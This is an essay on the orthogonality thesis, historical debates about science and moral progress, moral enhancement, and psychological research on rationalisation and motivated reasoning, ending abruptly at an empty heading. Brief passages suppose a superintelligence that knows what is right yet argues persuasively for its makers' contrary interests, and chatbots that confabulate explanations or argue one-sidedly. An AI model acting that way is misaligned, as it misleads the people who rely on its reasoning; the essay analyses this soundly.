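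A machine that could outwit people would very probably have these thoughts, if only because it would need to predict how people react to bribery. But it could understand that people value honour above winning and still choose its moves by their effect on winning. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that anyone who makes it must defend an added premise, either that no goal is really better than another or that a mind can see what is right without being moved by it. Bostrom's three possibilities provide part of that defence. The human examples show that intelligence can go with a willingness to revise one's goals, but not that it must, especially since people have many competing values and can use one to criticise another.

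So the thesis is probably true as a claim about which minds are possible, but it tells us little about which minds people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the modest claim to a much stronger one, and so exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom's own version doesn't justify that move, but he notes that giving a machine goals that respect people could be hard even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent.

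Heylighen thinks the thesis fails for language models, because they absorb human values from human writing. He argues that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that models' moral reasoning seems to improve along with their general reasoning.

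This is a good reason to expect language models to start out closer to human values than a randomly chosen mind would, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. Heylighen supposes that people seldom write down criminal plans, but crime novels, war histories and propaganda are full of them. He also accepts that developers need to train models to refuse requests from terrorists and blackmailers, and that users can sometimes get around this training. A high score on moral dilemmas shows that a model can work out what people consider right, but not that it will act accordingly when it has a task to finish.

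### Haldane and Russell on scientific power

People had a version of this argument about science long before anyone proposed a superintelligence. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a society in Cambridge, and published it in 1924 as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*. He predicted cheap light, energy from the wind, the abolition of disease, and children who would develop outside the womb.

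Haldane knew what science could do when misused. He had fought in the First World War and opened with a scene from one of its battles. He raised the objection that a human being armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches, and answered that science forces moral progress by making old evils unbearable. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without success. Then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations. He thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority, and he was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers".

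The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). Long experience of governments had convinced him that dominant groups would use science to increase their power. He argued that science helps people satisfy their desires but doesn't improve those desires. He observed that wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, and that dogs inherited this hunger and overeat when they can. He feared that people had likewise inherited a taste for rivalry, and that industry had given them the means to overindulge it.

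He thought businessmen had the same taste. Two rival oil companies would earn more if they merged, but merging would spoil the fun, just as it would spoil a football match if the teams took turns kicking the ball into each other's nets to score far more goals. On this account, a superintelligence that made both companies richer would not end their rivalry, because each wants to beat the other.

Russell also believed that intelligence would be enough to make the world "almost a paradise" if people acted in the way most likely to achieve what they deliberately wanted. That is too hopeful, because in a collective action problem everyone can reason perfectly and still end up worse off. His account of why people fail to see their interests is better. He wrote that someone with an impulse to hurt an enemy comes to believe that doing so is in their own interest. Without kindly impulses, he concluded,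 science "only makes men more cleverly diabolic". More intelligence would presumably help someone with an impulse to hurt an enemy make a more convincing case for the attack.

Later events partly support both Haldane and Russell. The League failed and a second world war came, as Haldane had said might happen, and states then founded the United Nations. They have not fought a third world war, probably in part because they fear nuclear weapons. But Haldane's mechanism depends on people fearing the consequences, not on their having better aims, and it requires them to survive each lesson. Russell was right that the new powers went to governments whose purposes had hardly changed.

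### Smarter people or better people?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu revived Russell's worry in a debate about drugs and genetic changes that might make people more intelligent. They argued that it is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good, and that science keeps giving more people the means of mass killing. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. If a million people could get one, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that any of them would use it. If a billion could, about a hundred would. Raising everyone's intelligence would speed up science, so that many people would have access to these weapons sooner. Persson and Savulescu therefore called for urgent research into moral enhancement, meaning ways of making people more altruistic and fair, by biological means if necessary.

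The bioethicist John Harris disputed nearly every step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) he denied that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes, and Harris responded with the example of a passenger who stopped a bomber on a flight carrying 290. He also argued that people would die if cognitive enhancement were delayed, because cleverer scientists would find vaccines sooner. He added that a well-meaning fool with a dangerous technology could do as much damage as a villain, and that cognitive enhancement might cure foolishness, which moral enhancement can't.

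Persson and Savulescu replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that the passenger was lucky to have the chance. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever be able to save that many. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. They accepted Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed people at the rate of a typical tribal society, two billion would have died rather than 100 million. But they said weapons had improved too, and that one outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth.

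They also denied wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, since researchers may need cognitive enhancement to discover how to enhance morality. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar argument against the original proposal in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, saying that delaying cognitive progress would also threaten moral enhancement.

Harris argues that moral improvement is largely better reasoning. He says racism rests on false beliefs about other groups and careless generalisation, rather than on a gut reaction like a fear of spiders, so education and clearer thinking can defeat it. He credits its decline over the past century to education, knowledge, public disapproval and legislation. But the last two work at least partly by shaming or penalising racist conduct, and they can succeed even with people whose beliefs stay the same. Persson and Savulescu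 agree that knowledge helps, but say that seeing racism is false doesn't remove every hostile reaction. They cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that old hatreds can return.

Harris admits that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. He calls the space between knowing the good and doing it the region of freedom, and fears that biological treatments would close it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to him, draws the opposite conclusion from this admission: if temptation often stops people from using the moral capacity they have, treatments could help them use it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say Harris sometimes sounds like Socrates, as when he writes that he just has to know what is right. Yet he also says that weak-willed people need to stiffen their sinews, and Persson and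 Savulescu can't see what that could mean except strengthening their motivation.

Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument, though Harris is right that much wrongdoing begins with false beliefs. Correcting those beliefs helps someone who already cares about other people, but a highly psychopathic person may know that others are suffering, and even that he ought to help, without wanting to.

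A machine could also prevent the worst acts without making anyone wiser or kinder. Persson and Savulescu imagine a "God Machine" that monitors every mind and, when somebody is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, makes that person reconsider or forget. Harris finds the idea horrific. Persson and Savulescu think the lost freedom matters little compared with the harm to victims, but they don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it leaves people's motives as they were.

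### Ethical knowledge without ethical motives

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to outthink people in ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of knowledge. He suggests that people who are unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the machine how they would judge it if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This would be useful even if there are no moral facts, because the machine would only have to predict people's own judgments. But there may be no single correct prediction. Two careful ways of extending a person's thinking might lead to opposite verdicts if, for example, the person read different books first.

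Suppose the machine correctly concludes that rich countries owe far more to people without clean water than they now give. For this conclusion to help, the machine's goals must lead it to report what it found. Bostrom argues that designers decide a machine's goals separately from how well it reasons, and a machine that served only its makers could know the answer and argue brilliantly for the opposite. Voters must also believe the answer, although they can't check it the way software checks a mathematical proof. Those who believe it must then care enough to pay. Persson and Savulescu describe people who sincerely think they ought to help the global poor but don't feel enough sympathy to resist spending the money on themselves.

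A superintelligence might be able to help with that last step. Bostrom expects it to develop fine control of human mood, emotion and motivation, among other technologies. Russell foresaw the difficulty in 1924, when he imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with kindness. The physiologists would first have to inject themselves, he wrote, or they would prefer to get rich by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Russell slightly overstates the difficulty. Many people already wish they were more generous and might gladly take such a drug, as some drinkers take a drug to help them stop, but the gang leader would have no reason to take it.

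## Is human reasoning mainly a way of justifying ourselves?

A voter may agree that his country owes more to people without clean water and still vote against the money. He can usually give a reason, such as that corrupt officials would steal it. That thought may have decided his vote, or he may have come up with it afterwards. Ernest Jones was confident that he could tell which reasons had actually moved people. Psychologists have since found a better method. They arrange a situation where they know what influenced a choice, then ask people to explain it.

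### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

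In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the words but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

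Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked what influenced them, they answer from a theory about what would plausibly influence someone, rather than from memory. Their best evidence is an experiment in which students read a scene from a John Updike novel where a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students' version included a description of the baby's messy crib, and others' left it out. The description made no measurable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact. The other students then read the description and predicted much the same effect. Students who had read the description as part of the scene seemed to know no more about how it had affected them than students who were guessing.

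The researchers admit they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses it" may often have been the true reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stockings study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That is a fair point about introspection, but rationalisation is about causes. A shopper may accurately remember comparing the stockings and still be wrong about why one pair seemed better.

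The real cause is much clearer in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Each half then sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test of one such patient in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to the left half of the patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient's right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a picture of a chicken, and the left hand pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient, whose speaking half had not seen the snow, said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

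The same patient, known as P.S., could read with both halves of his brain. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that when researchers showed the words "stand up" to the right half, he stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

He was one man with an unusual brain, so his answers can't show how often anyone else makes up reasons. But they show that a person can invent a reason without a cherished belief to protect. The part of his brain that produced speech had no information about the cause, and he gave a plausible explanation instead of saying he didn't know.

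### Did people really fail to notice?

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) looked for the same thing in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 such rounds, or at most 26% if later claims to have noticed are included.

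Independent raters found participants' explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the other one. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges this interpretation and suggests that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterwards correctly picked out 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they objected. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight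 said they had gone along and given reasons for the picture in front of them.

A second group of 23 people saw black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original test, and later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. So the challenge is strong for photographs that are easy to tell apart, and weaker for faces. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) gave people an easy way to object, a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", and they still accepted 77% of swapped faces. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which suggests that people sometimes notice a swap but stay silent out of deference.

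Someone who knows about the swap and explains the choice anyway is being polite or playing along, not deceiving himself. The original figures therefore probably overstate how often people fail to notice the swap, but on either reading, people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made.

### Moral judgement first, argument second

People have more at stake in moral disputes than in a pair of stockings, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks their reasons usually come after the judgement there too. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that quick, automatic reactions, which he calls intuitions, produce most moral judgements, and that people then look for arguments to support those judgements.

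Jonathan Haidt's 2001 paper "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention the danger of inbreeding, until they remember the contraception. Then they suggest that the pair may have suffered emotionally, although the story rules that out. Many end by saying that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. If the danger of inbreeding had produced their judgement, they should have become less sure once they saw that it didn't apply.

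But Haidt designed the story so that the usual reasons for condemning incest wouldn't apply. Someone may condemn incest because it usually does harm, and sensibly keep to that rule even when a storyteller says that this case did none. The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues later found that many readers didn't believe the story's claim that no harm was done.

Haidt's view resembles Hume's, but he gives other people a larger role. He thinks people seldom reason their way out of a moral judgement on their own, but often change each other's minds, because a friend's argument can make them see a case differently and so react to it differently. So even in his model, the voter who opposes aid might change his mind after talking to somebody who disagrees with him.

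### Why reasoning might have evolved for argument

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly to let people exchange arguments. On their view, reasoning that mostly defends what people already think looks like a failure only if its main purpose is to correct a lone thinker's mistakes.

In this theory, "reasoning" means only finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion. People draw most conclusions without being aware of any grounds for them, as when they see a face and judge that the person is angry. The theory explains how reasoning could have helped our ancestors, who depended on what others told them but risked being misled. Listeners protect themselves by asking whether they trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. This caution leads them to reject lies, but also true and useful messages from people they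 have no special reason to trust.

Arguments help with this problem. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. She gets a useful message, and he gets his point across.

The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments, because a speaker rarely persuades anyone by listing reasons against his own view. They will also be lazy. Martin can't foresee every objection Sarah might raise, so it is easier to offer the first decent argument and improve it if she objects. But a person reasoning alone has nobody to object. Suppose, for example, that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10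 cents, find some support for that answer and stop. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The theory predicts that listeners behave differently. They need to reject bad arguments to avoid being misled, but they also need to accept good ones to benefit from listening, so they should be demanding but fair when they judge other people's arguments.

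Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the choice blindness researchers tested this difference in 2016. People solved simple logic problems and gave their reasons. Later they saw one of their own answers, with their argument for it, presented as somebody else's. Among those who didn't report noticing the trick, more than half rejected their own argument. Some may have noticed and played along, but that wouldn't easily explain why they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

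Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, also report preliminary evidence that people judge equally strong arguments the same way whether they trust or distrust the source. However, people often become more confident in a firmly held opinion after reading an argument against it. Mercier argues that this happens because a weak argument gives them too little reason to change their minds, so they start thinking of replies. In a conversation, the other person could answer those replies, but readers get no answer.

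### The card problem

If people judge arguments better than they produce them, groups should do much better than individuals. The standard test is the psychologist Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show, say, E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

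Many people choose E and 4. The 4 is useless, because the rule also allows a consonant to have an even number. The right answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Wald and Smith report in *Collectivized Intellectualism* that people working alone get this right about 20% of the time. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 75% of those who worked in groups got it right.

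Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of finding the answer. If they voted without talking, the majority would be right only about 6% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Discussion can therefore bring a group close to the real result if one person with the right answer can nearly always convince the others. According to Mercier and Sperber, dozens of experiments have found that this happens on problems whose answers can be shown to be correct.

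So the theory doesn't support the strong claim that people use intellect only to justify themselves. If it is right, listeners can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they had rejected, and people who disagree can find the truth together even though each argues for their own side. The theory does support the weak claim for people reasoning alone about something they already feel sure of. It also suggests that groups whose members agree may become more extreme, because they pile up arguments that nobody examines.

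The card problem is also easy because it has a provable answer and nobody loses money if the 7 is right. Mercier and Sperber make their prediction for people who propose different solutions but share an interest in solving the problem. They give the example of twelve campaigners, mostly Quakers, who helped to end the British slave trade. All twelve opposed slavery, so they might have pushed one another towards demands that had no chance at the time. They seem to have avoided this because they disagreed about how to reach their goal and argued it out. A city council that wants clean water could argue just as usefully about filters. But if the gang that sells water has a seat, good listening may not be enough, because a member can see that an argument is sound and still vote against it.

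### Objections to the theory

One objection is that good arguments sometimes fail. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people say $10, because they count the extra $10 he paid to buy the horse back as a loss. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake didn't accept the correct solution unless the explanation dealt with the supposed loss. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people heard the solution from an experimenter and didn't discuss it in a group. This reply is reasonable, since in a discussion they could have asked about the missing $10.

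In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) doubts the evolutionary story and asks what a speaker gains by making others believe what he already believes. If both people have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely to be wrong as the listener. If the speaker knows more, he can share what he knows without any bias. Controlling other people's beliefs would be useful, but myside bias helps a speaker spread his own beliefs, whether or not spreading them is good for him.

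Mercier replies that it is efficient for people to start by assuming they are right and let their listeners sort out who is. He and Sperber compare this to two engineers choosing between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each argues for one design, each has to find only half of the arguments. Dogramaci answers that the reasons for and against most everyday choices aren't that hard to find, and that when people miss them, it is often because of myside bias.

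Another possible reply to Dogramaci is that people often believe what suits them, so they may benefit when others come to believe it too. A water seller who sincerely thinks pipes are unhealthy will profit if he convinces his neighbours. But this reply makes the theory less optimistic, because the bias then benefits the speaker at the listener's expense.

In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber proposed a second function for reasoning. People give reasons for their conduct to protect their reputations, and judge other people's reasons to decide whom to trust. Dogramaci also finds this puzzling. If the reasons people give are often not the ones that moved them, it is unclear why anyone should rely on those reasons. It may be partly because a public reason works as a commitment. A mayor who says she rejected one contractor for missing deadlines will look bad if she hires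 another who misses them, even if she really rejected the first out of dislike.

Dogramaci also asks why evolution would neglect solitary reasoning, since a hunter alone in the wild would surely have benefited from thinking clearly. The psychologist Jonathan Evans argued in a commentary published with the 2011 article that reasoning is for thinking as well as for arguing. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects a lone thinker's mistakes, but doubt that this explains why it evolved or why it has its biases. They also stress that reasoning isn't only for winning people over, because judging arguments helps listeners gain knowledge.

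Wald and Smith take a position in between. They think reasoning evolved to give individuals more accurate beliefs, but that it evolved to be done in groups, much as wolves hunt in packs although each wolf hunts to feed itself. Each member of a group explores one line of argument in depth, and the others catch the mistakes. Since this view also predicts that people reason better together, results from the card problem can't show which of the two theories is right. It is hard to think of evidence about early humans that could, but the finding that people reason better in groups holds either way.

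### Can a made-up reason be useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that rationalisation can be rational. Habit, instinct and custom shape much of what people do, and they often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. People who invent beliefs and desires that would make sense of an action, and then adopt them, may turn some of that information into something they can reason with.

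Suppose a woman has always avoided the well beside the tannery because her family did. When a visitor asks why, she says that tanneries make water unsafe. She has only just thought of this, so it can't be why she avoided the well. But the custom may have lasted because people who drank there fell ill. If so, her invented reason is roughly true, and it will help her avoid a well beside a tannery in a town her family never visited.

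Explaining a habit can teach us something only if something useful shaped the habit. The doctors who went on prescribing valerian were also explaining an inherited practice when they talked of antispasmodics, but they may have gained only confidence from it. Cushman's argument is therefore strongest where people soon feel the effects of bad habits, so that those habits tend to die out, and weak where a habit survives because it suits those who keep it. The voter who opposes aid has the second kind of habit, since he never meets the people who go without water.

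### Would a different kind of mind do the same?

The experiments point to two separate sources of made-up reasons, one of which is ignorance of what caused the action. The split-brain patient explained what his left hand was doing without knowing what had moved it, and any mind might do the same if the part that explains its actions can't observe the part that chooses them. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove that division, and might only make the guesses more convincing. Experiments can test whether the explanations AI systems give have this fault.

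The other source is the need to persuade. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people argue for their own side because their ancestors gained from winning over listeners. A machine that learned only from proofs, with a program checking each step, would have gained nothing from a merely plausible argument, so we have little reason to expect it to have this habit. But a chatbot learns from human writing, in which people mostly argue for what they already think, and its developers often train it further by rewarding answers that people like. This training is much closer to the pressure that Mercier and Sperber think shaped us.

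The theory also implies that the quality of a superintelligence's arguments would depend partly on its listeners. Speakers improve their arguments when listeners find faults in them, and have no reason to look further when the first argument succeeds. People might accept almost anything a far more capable mind told them, which would give it little reason to improve its arguments. Other machines could be more critical, but copies of one system might start out agreeing with each other, and listeners are most demanding when they disagree.

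## Do more intelligent people rationalise more?

Suppose two voters oppose paying for clean water abroad, and one is much better at statistics. If a new study finds that such aid works, the better statistician might see that the study is sound and change her mind, or she might find a flaw that the other voter would have missed. Mercier and Sperber's theory explains why people in general argue for their own side, but it doesn't show which response becomes more common as people get more intelligent.

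Greater intelligence could increase motivated reasoning, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Psychologists often test this by giving people a problem whose right answer either suits their views or doesn't, and they measure bias as the difference in accuracy between the two cases. The table uses invented figures to show what each possibility would look like.

| Group | Right when the answer is welcome | Right when it is unwelcome | Gap |
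|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Higher scorers, if ability increases bias | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Higher scorers, if ability leaves bias unchanged | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Higher scorers, if ability reduces bias | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

The higher scorers are right more often in all three cases. So even if ability increases bias, cleverer people may still have more accurate beliefs overall.

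Many popular articles suggest that cognitive ability increases bias. Skeptic's *The Selective Rationality Trap*, for example, concludes that intelligence can make you "a more effective advocate for your own side". The best-known evidence comes from two studies led by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School.

### Science knowledge and climate change

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. People with higher scores on these tests were very slightly less worried about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if people underrated the risk because they couldn't follow the science.

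People's values mattered far more than their test scores. Those who favoured clear social ranks and disliked interference with individuals gave an average rating of 3.15, while those who favoured equality and shared responsibility gave 7.4. Higher test scores went with slightly more worry in the egalitarian group and slightly less in the other, so the groups were furthest apart among the people with the highest scores. The gap also widened with test scores when the researchers asked about nuclear power.

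Kahan and his colleagues think this happens because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may find that his colleagues avoid him. An English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax can expect the same. Each does best by agreeing with the people around them, but everyone would gain if the public accepted the best evidence, so this is a kind of collective action problem. On this account, people who know more science are better at finding evidence for the opinion that suits them.

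However, the correlations between test scores and worry were only 0.08 in one camp and −0.12 in the other, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation within each. A survey also can't show how people reasoned. People who know a lot of science may read more about the climate, mostly by writers on their own side, and that alone could make the best-informed people in the two camps disagree more.

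### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan and his colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults, which they published as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Some participants read about a fictional trial of a cream for skin rashes and saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

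They had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Patients did better without the cream. Of the 128 people who went without it, 107 (84%) got better, compared with 223 (75%) of the 298 who used it. The cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table and about three times the 75 people who used the cream and got worse.

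Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the results favoured the cream. The skin cream problem is hard, but numeracy helped a great deal. Fewer than half of the people in the top half for numeracy solved it, compared with about 75% of those in the top tenth.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a fictional study of gun control. The rows compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and the columns counted cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. When the first column was headed "crime fell", the correct reading was that the ban seemed to do harm, since crime fell in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one. At a glance, though, the ban seemed to work, because crime fell in 223 of the cities that had one. Swapping the headings reversed both readings, so the correct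 one then favoured the ban.

Numeracy now helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven. Among conservative Republicans, those who got seven right were 21 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when the data counted against the ban, but only 3 points more likely when the data favoured it. Among liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when the data favoured the ban and 11 when they counted against it.

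As a result, bias was larger among more numerate people. Among the less numerate, people whose politics matched the correct answer outperformed those whose politics didn't by 25 points, while among the more numerate the gap was 45 points. The parties did not differ meaningfully on the skin cream problem.

Kahan and his colleagues believe that people stop thinking when they like the quick answer and look harder when they don't, but that only the more numerate can do the calculation that proves the quick answer wrong.

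Even on these figures, numeracy didn't make anyone worse at reading unwelcome data. The gap between the two sides grew because numerate people got more of the welcome answers right. The estimates were also rough, because only about 280 people saw each version. The 20-point increase in bias had a margin of error of 16 points.

### Did the result hold up?

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten later studies by other researchers. One, in Australia, reproduced the result, six failed to reproduce it, and three had mixed results.

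They count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) among the mixed results. "Preregistered" means the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't later pick the analysis that gave the most striking answer. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the replication, describe it as unsuccessful in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*.

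In their own experiment, Strömbäck and her colleagues gave similar tables to about 1,200 Swedes. More numerate people were less biased about whether taking in refugees affected crime, but more biased about whether gender quotas hurt companies' results. A 45-second time limit made no difference to bias, though it should have reduced it if people needed careful thought to defend their views.

Kahan's side did not accept the early failures to replicate. *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one failed attempt was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also argued that small samples of whoever was available might miss an effect found among ordinary Americans.

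Stagnaro and his colleagues designed their study to meet this reasonable objection. They tested 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original experiment, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Participants read tables with the same numbers as in the original experiment, but on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

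People were still 9 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their party. But numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.0 points in one case and 11.1 in the other. On gun control, the original topic, people's bias towards their own party was 19 points in the less numerate half and only 2 in the more numerate half, although that difference could be chance.

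The result of the largest and most representative test is consistent with most of the earlier attempts. People's politics do bias how they read data, but there is now little reason to think that numeracy generally makes this bias worse.

### Wanting something to be true, or already believing it

The original result is also hard to interpret. A conservative who dislikes gun bans usually also believes they don't work. If he misreads a table that favours a ban, he may be doing so out of loyalty to his party, or simply because the result surprises him.

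People have good reasons to treat surprising results differently. If a calculator shows that a town of 10,000 people uses less water than a single house, a careful engineer checks what she typed. If the figure is plausible, she moves on, and sometimes misses a mistake. Someone who checks only surprising answers and is good enough at arithmetic to find the mistakes will produce the pattern that Kahan and his colleagues found, even if she has no preference about which answer is true.

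Two honest people can also read a study correctly, reason well from it and still reach different conclusions. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that a ban reduces crime, and that studies of this kind are right 80% of the time. After one study finds that the ban doesn't reduce crime, she should still be 69% sure that it does. A neighbour who began only 10% sure should drop to about 3%.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the effects of party loyalty and prior beliefs by measuring both in three studies. Party identity affected people's reasoning even after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs, but its effect was no larger among more sophisticated reasoners. Prior beliefs did tend to have a larger effect on that group. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated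 reasoning* (2021), the same three researchers argue that the usual experiments often can't show that a wish for a particular conclusion caused the bias.

Stagnaro and his colleagues later found that prior beliefs affected more and less numerate people about equally, so this rival explanation may not be needed. Even if the explanation is right, it isn't entirely reassuring, because relying on prior beliefs is sensible only if they rest on good evidence, and people may have acquired them from friends who all vote the same way.

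### The German car and the American car

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own view. In one experiment, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer had this record, which was true, and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% of them thought Germany should go ahead.

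The gap was as large among students of above-average intelligence as among the rest. Part of it may reflect a reluctance to tell another country what to ban, but Stanovich and West also tested 15 opinions that tended to suit the people who held them, such as smokers' doubts about the dangers of second-hand smoke. The bias was no smaller in the more intelligent half for any of the 15. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article based partly on this research, calls myside bias "virtually independent of intelligence". Students at one university differ less in intelligence than the general public, which makes any link between intelligence and bias harder to detect, but several of the correlations were zero.

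Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their beliefs aside. A false conclusion can still follow from its premises, as in "Everything that people smoke is good for their health; people smoke cigarettes; so cigarettes are good for their health." When the instructions warned people to judge only whether a conclusion followed, the more intelligent did better. Without a warning, they were apparently no better at noticing that they should set their beliefs aside.

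Tests of rational thinking cover many skills besides avoiding myside bias, and more intelligent people generally do better on them. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and a common ability measured by several of these tests. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but it is low enough that some intelligent people could still reason badly.

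Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several well-known biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each. The more able students had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. Their confidence may sometimes have been justified, since able people do avoid some errors more often. But students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than students with one.

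These results count against the hope that intelligence cures bias, but they don't show that it makes bias worse. If myside bias stays the same while knowledge and skill increase, people should still end up with more true beliefs.

### Research since 2024

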